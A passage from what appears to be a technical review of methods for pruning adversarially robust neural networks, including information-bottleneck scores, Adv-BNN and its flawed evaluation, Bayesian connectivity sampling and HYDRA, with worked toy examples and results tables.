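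Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, study policies that control simulated robots while an attacker tampers with what the policy observes. They prove that setting individual weights to zero can never raise a certain upper limit on how much performance the attacker can take away. For each layer $\ell$, the limit depends on the size of the weight matrix $W_\ell$, through

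$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Big\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\,\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Big\},$$

leaving out a constant for the nonlinearities. $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the other two norms are the largest column sum and row sum of absolute weights. Deleting a weight can only lower or preserve each of these, so the product can't rise.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish everything the title claims. The theorem concerns an upper limit on sensitivity, and actual sensitivity can rise while that limit falls. Suppose two units respond to the same input $x$ with $5x$ and $-4x$, and the next layer adds them to get $x$. Removing the second unit changes the sum to $5x$, which is five times as sensitive, while the upper limit $\tilde L$ falls from 9.1 to 5.

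The theorem also limits how far an attack can lower performance, but performance under attack can still be poor. A policy with all its weights set to zero, for example, loses nothing when attacked, because it ignores its observations. The toy classifier has a milder version of this problem. When unit A is removed, the largest score change an attacker can cause falls from 4.2 to 4.0, as the theorem suggests, but the adversarial loss rises from 1.46 to 2.13. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second result, which adds a term for the performance lost to pruning itself. In experiments on three simulated robots, they found the best balance at moderate sparsity, with up to 25% higher certified robustness and at least 95% of the original clean performance.

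The two 2025 papers conflict less than they appear to, because they hold different things fixed. Pedley and colleagues leave the surviving weights unchanged, so pruning makes every layer's weights smaller overall. Barsbey and colleagues control the overall size of the weights, so when fewer units are important, each one is stronger. Pedley and colleagues note that training after pruning can enlarge the weights again, in which case their guarantee no longer covers the change.

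Adversarial Neural Pruning prunes and trains at the same time, and weight decay restrains the remaining weights without fixing their size. Its surviving units have an estimated distortion of roughly 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a full adversarially trained network, as one would expect if they had grown stronger to replace the pruned units. If so, the mask improved robust accuracy even though the network came to rely on fewer, stronger units, and combining it with the limits on filter size that Barsbey and colleagues tried might improve robust accuracy further.

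## Ranking units by signal and noise: the adversarial information bottleneck

A binary mask tests a unit by removing it. The appendix of *Adversarial Neural Pruning* describes a less drastic test, which adds noise to every unit's output and learns how much noise the network can tolerate. Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018) introduced the idea in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, where they used it on clean images to make networks smaller.

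### From the bottleneck to a score

The *mutual information* $I(a;b)$ measures, in nats, how much knowing $a$ tells you about $b$. It is zero when the two are independent. An information bottleneck asks each layer to take as little as possible from the layer before while still predicting the label. For a layer with output $z$, a previous layer with output $h$, and a label $y$, training should minimise

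$$\gamma\, I(z;h) - I(z;y),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much compression is worth. (Here $\gamma$ is unrelated to Euler's constant.)

To make the first term computable, Dai and colleagues multiply each unit's ordinary output $f(h)$ by Gaussian noise with a learned mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$z = (\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\, f(h), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$ this is a normal network. The exact mutual information would require the distribution of $z$ over all inputs, which nobody can write down for a deep network. So they replace that distribution with a Gaussian around zero with variance $\xi$. The average KL divergence from the noisy output to this Gaussian is an upper bound on $I(z;h)$. For one unit, twice the divergence is

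$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,f^2}{\xi} - \log\frac{\sigma^2 f^2}{\xi} - 1\right].$$

The variance that makes this smallest is $\xi = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. Substituting it turns the first fraction into 1 on average, which cancels the $-1$ and leaves

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + \psi, \qquad \psi = \log\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[\log f^2].$$

Dai and colleagues drop $\psi$ because they got good compression without it. The penalty on a layer is then $\gamma$ times the sum of $\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ over its units, and the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, ranks the units. A unit with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has a ratio of 100 and contributes 4.62 to the sum. A unit with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$ has a ratio of 0.01 and contributes 0.01. Because the logarithm flattens out, ten units with a ratio of 10 contribute 24 in total, about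 five times as much as one unit with a ratio of 100. Training therefore tends to concentrate information in a few units and suppress the rest.

The score depends only on the ratio of a unit's $\mu$ to its $\sigma$. Multiplying both by ten and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by ten changes the unit's distortion but not the predictions or the score.

### Why a low ratio marks a unit for removal

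When $\mu = 0$, the penalty is zero whatever $\sigma$ is, so $\sigma$ affects only the predictions. Noise normally makes those worse, so training lowers $\sigma$ too, and the unit's output goes to zero. In practice, training stops before the ratio reaches zero. But if $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the next layer has learned to work with noise ten times as large as the unit's average signal, and deleting the unit loses only that signal.

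Dropping $\psi$ leaves a gap in this argument. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half. At $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ its penalty is zero, but it still transmits $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, because its noisy output is exactly 0 for the first half and almost never 0 for the second. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that $\psi$ can be arbitrarily large for units like this, which makes the bound useless. They treat the bottleneck as loose inspiration and justify the method with an analysis of the final objective and with experiments.

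Those experiments gave good results for 2018. On MNIST, their fully connected network kept 97 inputs and hidden layers of 71 and 33 units, with 1.6% error. (The bottleneck network in Lee and colleagues' comparison was larger but had the same error, so tuning evidently matters.) On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 kept 5.45% of its weights with 6.5% error, while Neklyudov and colleagues' method kept 7.01% with 7.5% error. The exact pruning threshold hardly mattered because the useful and useless units were clearly separated.

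### The ratio and the keep probability

The two scores have more in common than their formulas suggest. A mask that is 1 with probability $\pi$ has mean $\pi$ and variance $\pi(1-\pi)$, so its own signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^2}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

the odds of keeping the unit. A keep probability of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of 99.

A simple case shows what training does with each. Hold the other units fixed, and suppose that the summed training loss is a quadratic function of the number that multiplies the unit's output. Let $C$ be the rise in that loss when the multiplier goes from its best value to zero. Minimising the loss plus $\gamma\log(1+\mu^2/\sigma^2)$ over both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives

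$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{C}{\gamma} - 1\right).$$

This is the old relevance-determination rule in another form. A unit worth less than $\gamma$ disappears, and above that the ratio grows in proportion to what the unit is worth. With $\gamma = 1$ for the bottleneck and β = 1 for beta-Bernoulli dropout, the scores compare as follows:

| Contribution $C$ (nats) | Best keep probability | Odds of keeping | Best $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ |
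|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.91 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 98 | 99 |

The scores nearly coincide for valuable units but differ for weak ones, which the beta-Bernoulli penalty scores close to zero with little distinction between them, while the bottleneck still ranks them. The bottleneck penalty doesn't force a gap between kept and removed units, so the clear separation that Dai and colleagues saw must come from how the network's weights adapt.

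The agreement depends on the loss being quadratic. The keep probability depends on the loss with the unit fully present and fully absent. With the noise ratio, a unit can be partly present, and the ratio depends mostly on how the loss behaves near the unit's normal output. Suppose a unit works perfectly while its multiplier is positive and is useless otherwise. It tolerates a lot of noise, so its best ratio is only about 23 even if removing it would add 100,000 nats to the loss. A unit with a quadratic loss, whose removal would add only 50 nats, gets a ratio of 49 and ranks above it. The keep probability would correctly rank the first unit higher.

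Like the keep probability, the ratio handles redundancy poorly. Comparing ratios across layers also requires care. In VGG-16, Dai and colleagues divide $\gamma$ by the side length of each convolutional layer's feature maps, so the same contribution produces a lower ratio in later layers, where the maps are smaller.

### Moving the prediction term to attacked inputs

For the adversarial version, Madaan and colleagues change only the images on which the network has to predict the label. With $\tilde x$ for the attacked image and $i$ for the layer, the objective is

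$$\sum_i \gamma_i \sum_k \log\left(1+\frac{\mu_{ik}^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\right) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\mu,\sigma;\,\tilde x, y)\big].$$

The penalty keeps the same form. Once $\psi$ is eliminated, the penalty contains no inputs, so an attack can affect the ranking only through the prediction loss. As with the beta-Bernoulli mask, the objective has no separate term for the clean loss.

Restoring $\psi$ might not help much. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) trained small networks on MNIST under one-step attacks of varying strength and found that the standard bottleneck's complexity term barely differed between them. The evidence is limited because the dataset is easy and the attack is weak, but it suggests that the amount of information a layer takes in is a poor guide to whether an attacker can exploit it.

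The ranking needs a learned mean because noise tolerance alone measures how sensitive the loss is to a unit, and a harmful unit can affect the loss as much as a helpful one. In the toy classifier, the attack leaves unit A with an output of 0.8 and unit B with −2. If both means stayed at 1 and training adjusted only the noise, a given relative amount of noise would do about six times as much damage in B as in A. B would therefore get the higher ratio, although removing it lowers the adversarial loss. When training can also change the means, it pushes B's towards zero, because the adversarial loss keeps falling as that mean drops from 1 to 0.

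The formula in the October 2019 version has a problem of scale. Dai and colleagues multiply the prediction loss by the number of layers. The adversarial version omits this factor, so the same $\gamma$ penalises a deep network much more heavily. A smaller $\gamma$ would compensate, but Madaan and colleagues list values up to 60 for VGG-16. At $\gamma = 20$, one unit with a ratio of 100 would add 92 nats to the loss, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image. Training on the formula as printed would therefore remove every unit. The code presumably sums the loss over the training set or divides the penalty by the number of training images. In that case $\gamma = 20$ amounts to 0.0004 nats per CIFAR image, close to the break-even point of the beta-Bernoulli version.

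### Results under attack

Madaan and colleagues tested the bottleneck with the same networks and 40-step PGD attack as their main method. The 2020 results for both masks include the distortion penalty, but the October 2019 version of *Adversarial Neural Pruning* also gives figures without it:

| Robust accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained adversarial training, no pruning (2019) | 88.26% | 52.25% | 19.86% |
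| Bottleneck alone (2019) | 89.01% | 52.13% | 20.43% |
| Beta-Bernoulli alone (2019) | 89.12% | 55.31% | 21.29% |
| Bottleneck with distortion penalty (2020) | 90.11% | 53.41% | 21.53% |
| Beta-Bernoulli with distortion penalty (2020) | 91.31% | 56.21% | 22.35% |

The beta-Bernoulli version does better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck beats pretrained adversarial training only with the distortion penalty, and then by about 1.2 points. The table gives no standard deviations for the bottleneck, but the 3.2-point gap between the two masks on CIFAR-10 is several times the usual spread between runs.

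On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck is better described as a way to shrink a robust network than to make one more robust. It removed 76.5% of the units and had a clean accuracy of 87.41%, compared with 87.50% for the full pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy of 59.77% was the highest of the adversarially trained networks in the 2019 comparison, two points above the beta-Bernoulli mask.

The gain may be missing because adversarial training already does much to separate robust features from non-robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features without any mask, and suggests that this happens because every feature an attacker can flip raises the training loss. This can't fully explain the missing gain, because the beta-Bernoulli mask added about three points to the same kind of training. The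 type of noise may also matter. Gaussian noise disturbs every surviving unit on every pass, which may weaken the PGD attacks used in training, while a keep probability near 1 leaves most units untouched. Poorer tuning of $\gamma$ would also explain the result, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Differences in size also complicate the CIFAR-100 comparison. The beta-Bernoulli mask has the higher reported sparsity, at 66.63% against 64.75% for the bottleneck. But according to the unit counts in the appendix, the bottleneck pruned more, leaving about 1,175 units against 1,572 for the mask. If those counts are right, some of the bottleneck's lower robust accuracy may come from its smaller network.

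The choice of loss had a much larger effect than the choice of score. When the bottleneck was trained on clean images, robust accuracy was 12.35% on CIFAR-10 and 2.73% on CIFAR-100, compared with 12.02% and 2.95% for the unpruned networks. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 5.66%, compared with zero for both the unpruned network and the clean beta-Bernoulli mask.

### Using noise to separate robust from non-robust units

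Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, use noise to label feature units as robust or non-robust, whereas the ranking so far decides which units to keep. They inject noise into each unit, evaluate how information flows through the representation, and label the unit according to the size of its noise. The resulting features correlate strongly with the network's predictions on attacked images. Kim, Lee and Ro also built an attack that strengthens the gradient of the non-robust features, and found it effective at breaking robustness.

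That attack is good evidence that the split identifies units an attacker can use. It doesn't establish that an engineer should prune them, since a non-robust unit may still contribute a lot to clean accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes earlier bottleneck work as showing that only a subset of non-robust features drives adversarial predictions, which would be a reason not to remove them all. Its own experiments use unaltered test images that robust models classify better than standard models do, and it argues that non-robust features can mislead a standard model on these images too. Removing the right non-robust units might therefore also lower the clean loss on such images.

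Other recent work applies the bottleneck to related problems. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) uses it with two teacher networks to try to reduce the clean accuracy a network loses to adversarial training. *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (2026) makes the strength of its sparsity penalty trainable. A similar approach could remove the need to search for $\gamma$ in adversarial pruning if the training signal included attacked images.

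## Posteriors over weights: Adv-BNN and Bayesian connectivity sampling

Noise ratios and keep probabilities describe whole units, while the weights behind them remain single numbers. Adv-BNN and Bayesian connectivity sampling instead put a distribution on the weights and train it on attacked inputs. Adv-BNN learns a Gaussian for every weight and removes none. Bayesian connectivity sampling keeps a fixed number of weights, selected through a combination of chance and the loss. Getting a ranking from Adv-BNN would be fairly easy, but getting one from connectivity sampling would take a lot of extra work.

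### A Gaussian for every weight

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combine adversarial training with the kind of Bayesian network that Blundell and colleagues had trained on clean images. Each weight $j$ has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independent of the others, and the network draws fresh weights on every pass. The prior is a normal distribution around zero with one standard deviation, $s_0$, for all weights. The KL term for a single weight is then

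$$\mathrm{KL}_j = \log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac12.$$

Training minimises the loss on attacked inputs plus this penalty:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[L(\theta, x_n+\delta, y_n)\big] + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}_j,$$

where $q$ is the distribution from which the network draws its weights $\theta$. Liu and colleagues write α for β and allow values up to 1, because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network.

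The attacker maximizes the loss averaged over draws of the weights, so it has to find one change to the image that works on most draws, without knowing which draw will classify the image. In each training step, PGD draws new weights at each of its steps. The attacked images then stay fixed while a gradient step updates the means and standard deviations of the weights. To classify an image, the network averages its label probabilities over several draws, and Liu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 were enough.

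They note that the objective at β = 1 is still a lower bound on the log probability of the clean labels, though looser than the usual one. This is correct, since the fit on attacked images can't be better than the fit on clean ones. But the $q$ that maximizes this bound is generally not the one closest to the ordinary posterior, so having a valid bound doesn't make $q$ an approximation to that posterior.

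The 2018 results looked strong. The table compares Adv-BNN with adversarial training of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (larger photographs, with only 5,000 for training) and on a subset of ImageNet:

| | Limit ε | Clean, ordinary network | Clean, Adv-BNN | Robust, ordinary network | Robust, Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
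| ImageNet subset | 0.01 | 48.7% | 47.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |

In Madaan and colleagues' comparison, Adv-BNN led adversarial training of an ordinary network by only 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. The 2018 table showed a much larger gain of 14 points on CIFAR-10, with a drop of 0.6 in clean accuracy. The baseline in that table was probably undertrained or poorly tuned.

### Ranking weights by mean and spread

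Liu and colleagues do not prune weights, but they learn a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each one, and Blundell and colleagues ranked weights by the ratio of these two quantities, $|\mu_j|/\sigma_j$. A weight that has no effect on the loss ends up with the prior's mean of zero and standard deviation of $s_0$, so its ratio is zero.

For other weights, suppose that the summed adversarial loss is a quadratic function of the weight with curvature $h$, and let $C$ be the rise in that loss when the weight goes from its best value to zero. Minimising the objective gives

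$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{2C}{\beta}\cdot\frac{h}{h+\beta/s_0^2}.$$

When the data constrain the weight much more tightly than the prior does, the second factor is close to 1 and the squared ratio is about $2C/\beta$. A weight whose removal would raise the loss by 50 nats then has a ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ of about 10 at β = 1. Lowering β raises all the ratios by about the same factor, so the order hardly changes, but more weights would pass a fixed cutoff.

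The ranking still depends on which loss the network trains on. In the earlier toy classifier, suppose unit A's multiplier is fixed at 1 and unit B's has a Gaussian distribution with a prior standard deviation of 10. With 20 clean training inputs and β = 1, the fitted mean is about 16 and the standard deviation about 6.4, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5. On attacked inputs, the mean falls to about 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.8, giving a ratio of 0.2. A signal-to-noise ranking from a clean Bayesian network would therefore favour B, while one from Adv-BNN would put it near the bottom. As with Adversarial Neural Pruning, the clean loss does not separately affect the Adv-BNN ranking.

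Treating the Gaussians as independent is a bigger problem for weights than it was for masks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights within a convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated, and that their approximation can then be very inaccurate. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, the best independent Gaussians have standard deviations 2.3 times too small, so both ratios are 2.3 times too large. Highly correlated weights can often replace each other, so one of each such pair may be safe to remove. The ranking therefore overrates some of the best candidates for pruning.

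The ratios score individual weights, so they have to be combined to score a unit. The simplest way is to add up the squared ratios of the unit's incoming weights, as Dhahri and colleagues did with their own posterior. Under the quadratic approximation and with independent weights, that sum is proportional to the increase in loss from removing the unit. But the sum also includes the error from ignoring correlations, across as many as a few thousand weights per filter.

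### Attacks have to average over the draws

Liu and colleagues argued that PGD can work against random weights because the noise cancels out over many steps. They tested this with up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy barely changed after the first 20. But *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) showed that the attack was too weak.

PGD does poorly when it takes each step after only one draw of the weights. Suppose the gradient for some pixel averages 1 over the draws, with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then has the correct sign only 58% of the time. If it takes four steps to move the pixel from its original value to the perturbation limit, the pixel moves back and forth, and its long-run average position is 47% of the way to its worst value. Running PGD for longer doesn't improve this average. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws before each step gives the correct sign 90% of the time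 and raises the pixel's average position to 97% of the way.

Zimmermann ran both kinds of attack on the published STL-10 model for 150 steps, averaging predictions over 40 draws. He also retuned adversarial training for the ordinary network and trained a version of Adv-BNN on the averaged attack:

| STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
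|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The averaged attack removes the published model's entire advantage. Zimmermann concludes that there is no strong evidence that Adv-BNN is more robust, and he thinks the small lead in the last row may come from tuning. Adv-BNN does match the retuned network at the smaller limit with 6 points more clean accuracy. But Liu and colleagues' baseline had even higher clean accuracy and was only 3 points less robust, so the three networks may just balance the two losses differently.

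He tested only STL-10, because the published code for the other datasets had problems. It would still be unwise to rely on any robust accuracy for Adv-BNN measured with an attack that uses one draw per step. This could include the 51.87% that Madaan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, if their PGD attack used one draw per step.

### Robustness from the posterior alone

Adv-BNN trains on attacked images, so it doesn't show whether a posterior learned on clean images would protect a network. There is a reasonable argument that it should. If the toy classifier had a third input that was always zero in the training data, a single trained network may well have a large multiplier on that input, left over from its random starting point, and an attacker could exploit it. The posterior for that multiplier is the same as the prior, which has a mean of zero, so changing the third input doesn't change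 the score averaged over the posterior. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so a deep network could have many input directions like this one.

The argument fails for directions that carry information about the label. With B's clean posterior from above, the attack lowers the average score of a class +1 input from 2.6 to −0.8. About nine in ten draws then give the wrong class, and so does their average. B is a useful but non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. No amount of uncertainty about the weights will move the posterior away from B, because B predicts the label in the clean data.

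In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claim, made in several earlier papers, that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They attacked three uses of such networks: predicting a label from the posterior average, detecting attacked inputs by their high uncertainty, and detecting unfamiliar kinds of input. Even relatively simple attacks succeeded in all three. Some of the networks were trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior than independent Gaussians do, so crude approximation can't fully explain the failures. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in the earlier papers.

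Liu and colleagues had already seen the same on a smaller scale. Their Bayesian network was no more robust than an ordinary one until they trained it on attacked images. They suggest combining adversarial training with random weights could still help, because adversarial training keeps the loss from changing sharply around the training images but is much less effective around test images, where random weights might also smooth the loss. This is plausible, but little of the improvement it was meant to explain remains in Zimmermann's results.

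Training on attacked inputs also brings back the difficulty that worst-case label probabilities don't sum to one. (For a class +1 input to the original toy classifier, they are 0.23 and 0.0007.) One repair is to give the attacker a probability distribution $r(\delta \mid x)$ that doesn't depend on the label, and to average over it:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r(\delta\mid x)}\big[p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta)\big].$$

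These probabilities sum to one, and they give a valid posterior with an explicit assumption about the attacker. However, it prepares the network for a typical attack instead of the worst one. PGD also uses the correct label to choose how to change the input, which the formula rules out.

### Sampling the connections

Bayesian connectivity sampling builds on *deep rewiring*, a method for training a network that has very few connections from the start. In Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Rewiring*, every possible connection $k$ has a sign $s_k$ of +1 or −1 that never changes and a strength $\theta_k$ that training adjusts. An open connection has the weight $s_k\theta_k$. Each training step changes the strengths of the open connections by

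$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_k} - \eta\lambda_1 + \sqrt{2\eta T}\;\nu_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $E$ is the loss, and $\nu_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The constant pull $\lambda_1$ towards zero comes from the prior, and the temperature $T$ sets the strength of the noise.

If the step makes $\theta_k$ negative, the connection closes. The algorithm then picks a closed connection at random and opens it with a strength of zero, so that exactly $K$ connections are open after every step. For example, with a strength of 0.02, a gradient of 0.5, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and no noise, the new strength is $0.02 - 0.05 - 0.001 = -0.031$, so the connection closes. In ordinary training, the weight would have changed sign instead. Whether a newly opened connection survives depends mostly on the gradient. It tends to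 grow if strengthening it would lower the loss, and otherwise it soon closes again.

Taking gradient steps with noise of this size is called Langevin dynamics, a known way to sample from a posterior. Bellec and colleagues prove that with rewiring the procedure still samples from the posterior (sharpened or flattened by $T$), restricted to networks with $K$ connections. The proof assumes continuous time, so the result holds only approximately for real training with small batches.

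On clean images, the method trained very sparse networks. A digit classifier with 1% of its connections reached 96.3% accuracy, less than 2 points below the full network. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached 84.1% accuracy with 5% of its connections and came close to the full network's accuracy with 20%. At the lowest connection counts on MNIST and a speech dataset, pruning a full network failed completely, while rewiring still gave usable networks.

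### Adding the robust loss

*Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2021) replaces the clean loss in this scheme with a robust one. The method, which later papers also call BCS-P or BSR-Net, minimises the robust loss minus the log of the sparse prior. With Bellec and colleagues' prior, the update rule is the one above with $E = L_{\text{robust}}$. *Balance is Essence* (2023) summarises the method as pruning negative weights and growing new ones at random. That is accurate only if "negative" refers to the strength $\theta_k$, since a connection with a sign of −1 has a negative weight and stays open.

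Özdenizci and Legenstein used three robust losses: standard adversarial training ($w = 0$); TRADES, where $\kappa$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness; and robust self-training, which adds extra images with labels predicted by a network.

*Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling* describes the rewiring as learning the connections and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy at the same time. The engineer still chooses how much each counts, because that choice is part of the loss. Unlike the October 2019 version of Adversarial Neural Pruning, the method uses the same loss to determine which connections exist and how strong they are.

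In the toy classifier, suppose A's connection is in place and B's has just opened with a strength of zero. Under standard adversarial training, any increase in B's strength raises the loss, so B's connection closes. Under TRADES, it grows if $\kappa$ is below about 3.3 and closes if $\kappa$ is higher. That threshold is far above the 0.22 at which removing the original unit B starts to lower the loss. The thresholds differ because a connection that starts at zero can stop growing at a harmless strength, whereas the original B has a multiplier of 20.

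The main experiments tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD attacks, at up to 99% sparsity, or about 100-fold compression. In their own 2021 comparisons, Özdenizci and Legenstein report that, with standard adversarial training, their method outperformed HYDRA and an adversarial version of ADMM, two methods that prune with robustness in mind. They also report state-of-the-art results with TRADES and robust self-training, compared with methods that start from a dense, robustly trained network.

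The connectivity sampling experiments also included attacks that only query the network, without using its gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and up to 1,000 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The 99% sparse networks kept much of their robustness under these attacks, which makes it less likely that misleading gradients explain the PGD results. Connectivity sampling is also easier to test than Adv-BNN. It uses randomness during training, but the finished network has fixed weights, so an attacker doesn't need to average over draws.

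Rewiring did better than two baselines with fixed connections. In one, the connections were placed at random. In the other, each layer had as many connections as the sampler had settled on for that layer. The second comparison, which is missing for Adversarial Neural Pruning, shows that the number of connections per layer does not fully explain the benefit. It does not show whether the sampler finds better connections or rewiring itself makes training easier, because the sampler chooses connections and rewires the network at the same time.

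### A sample instead of a ranking

At the end of training, each connection is either open or closed. Closed connections have no score, because deep rewiring stores nothing about them to save memory. Open connections have strengths, but a low strength can mean either that the connection is unimportant or that it opened recently.

In principle the sampler does contain a ranking. Bellec and colleagues also describe a soft version, in which closed connections keep making random moves between zero and some lower limit $-m$ until they reopen by chance. Hold the other connections fixed, and suppose again that the loss is quadratic in the strength, with curvature $h$, and that removing the connection would raise the summed loss by $C$. If $C$ is well above $T$ and $\pi$ is the share of time for which the connection is open, then approximately

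$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{C}{T} + \log\frac{\sqrt{2\pi_0 T/h}}{m}, \qquad \pi_0 \approx 3.14.$$

At $T = 1$ this has the same form as the single-mask rule at the start, where the log odds of keeping a unit were its prior log odds plus its total contribution. So recording how often each connection is open would give its keep probability, and the connections could be sorted by that probability.

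The practical obstacle is the amount of sampling. If a network has 15 million possible connections and 1,000 closed ones open at each step, trying each connection once on average would take about 15,000 steps, or 38 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. A useful estimate needs many tries per connection, at a constant temperature and with the other weights roughly settled. Bellec and colleagues instead lowered the temperature during training on CIFAR-10, which helps the network settle on one good configuration but makes the record of earlier ones less useful.

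With a ranking, an engineer can train first and choose the cutoff after looking at the scores, but connectivity sampling requires choosing the number of connections, $K$, before training. If a network with 5% of its connections turns out to be too large, the result doesn't show which of them to remove next. The engineer has to train again with a smaller $K$ or score the surviving weights by some other method. Retraining may select quite different connections, so the smaller network's connections need not be a subset of the larger one's.

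A closed connection isn't necessarily useless. Bellec and colleagues found that connections kept opening and closing at a steady rate even after accuracy had stopped improving, so the final set depends partly on when training stops. If two connections do the same job, one of them may be open at the end by chance. This makes it harder to tell what each connection contributes, but it helps in building a small network. The sampler evaluates each connection alongside the others that are open at the time, so it can keep either one of an interchangeable pair without keeping both. A method that gives each connection an independent probability of being kept can't represent that choice.

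Removing connections also doesn't remove many units. A filter that reads 256 feature maps through 3 × 3 patches has 2,304 incoming weights. If 99% of all connections were closed at random, such a filter would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing all its weights. The sampler doesn't close connections at random, but most filters could easily keep a few dozen weights each. The network then takes little memory to store but may not run faster on ordinary hardware.

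Özdenizci and Legenstein used a different approach in later work on *spiking networks*, whose neurons send brief on-or-off signals and which can use much less energy on suitable hardware. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, they and their coauthors (Schmolli, Baronig et al., 2025) found that adversarial training of very sparse spiking networks from scratch was not feasible. They therefore train an ordinary network robustly, prune it with learned scores that involve no posterior, and convert what remains into a spiking network. They then continue adversarial training with the pruning mask frozen, using a TRADES-style loss with $\kappa = 2$. They report up to 100 times fewer weights to store and an estimated 8.6-fold gain in energy efficiency over dense spiking networks.

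They faced a problem much like Zimmermann's in their attacks. A spiking neuron's output jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, so both training and attacks rely on a smooth substitute. An attack that uses the same substitute as training may fail for that reason alone, so Schmolli and colleagues let the attacker try several substitutes.

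## Scores without a posterior, and a common test

Most methods for pruning robust networks use scores without a posterior, as Schmolli and colleagues did for their spiking networks. Many of these scores also depend on the adversarial loss, so comparing Bayesian methods with them is a useful way to check how much a prior and a posterior add. Two such methods, HYDRA and Masking Adversarial Damage, start from an adversarially trained network, score every weight, remove the lowest-scoring weights and continue adversarial training with the rest.

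### HYDRA: scores learned by gradient descent

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, freeze the weights $\theta$ and train one score $s_j$ per weight on attacked images $\tilde x$:

$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta\odot M(s,k),\,\tilde x,\,y)\big],$$

where $M(s,k)$ is 1 for the $k$ highest scores and 0 for the others. (HYDRA ranks by the absolute value of a signed score, and $s_j$ stands for that absolute value.) Like any on/off mask, $M$ has no useful slope, so the backward pass pretends that the slope is 1, which gives the update

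$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - \eta\,\theta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_j m_j)}.$$

For a weight that has not been removed, $-\theta_j\,\partial L/\partial(\theta_j m_j)$ is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise without it. The score therefore sums estimates of the weight's contribution to the adversarial loss. Removed weights still get updates and can return, whereas a unit whose keep probability has fallen close to zero gets almost no gradient.

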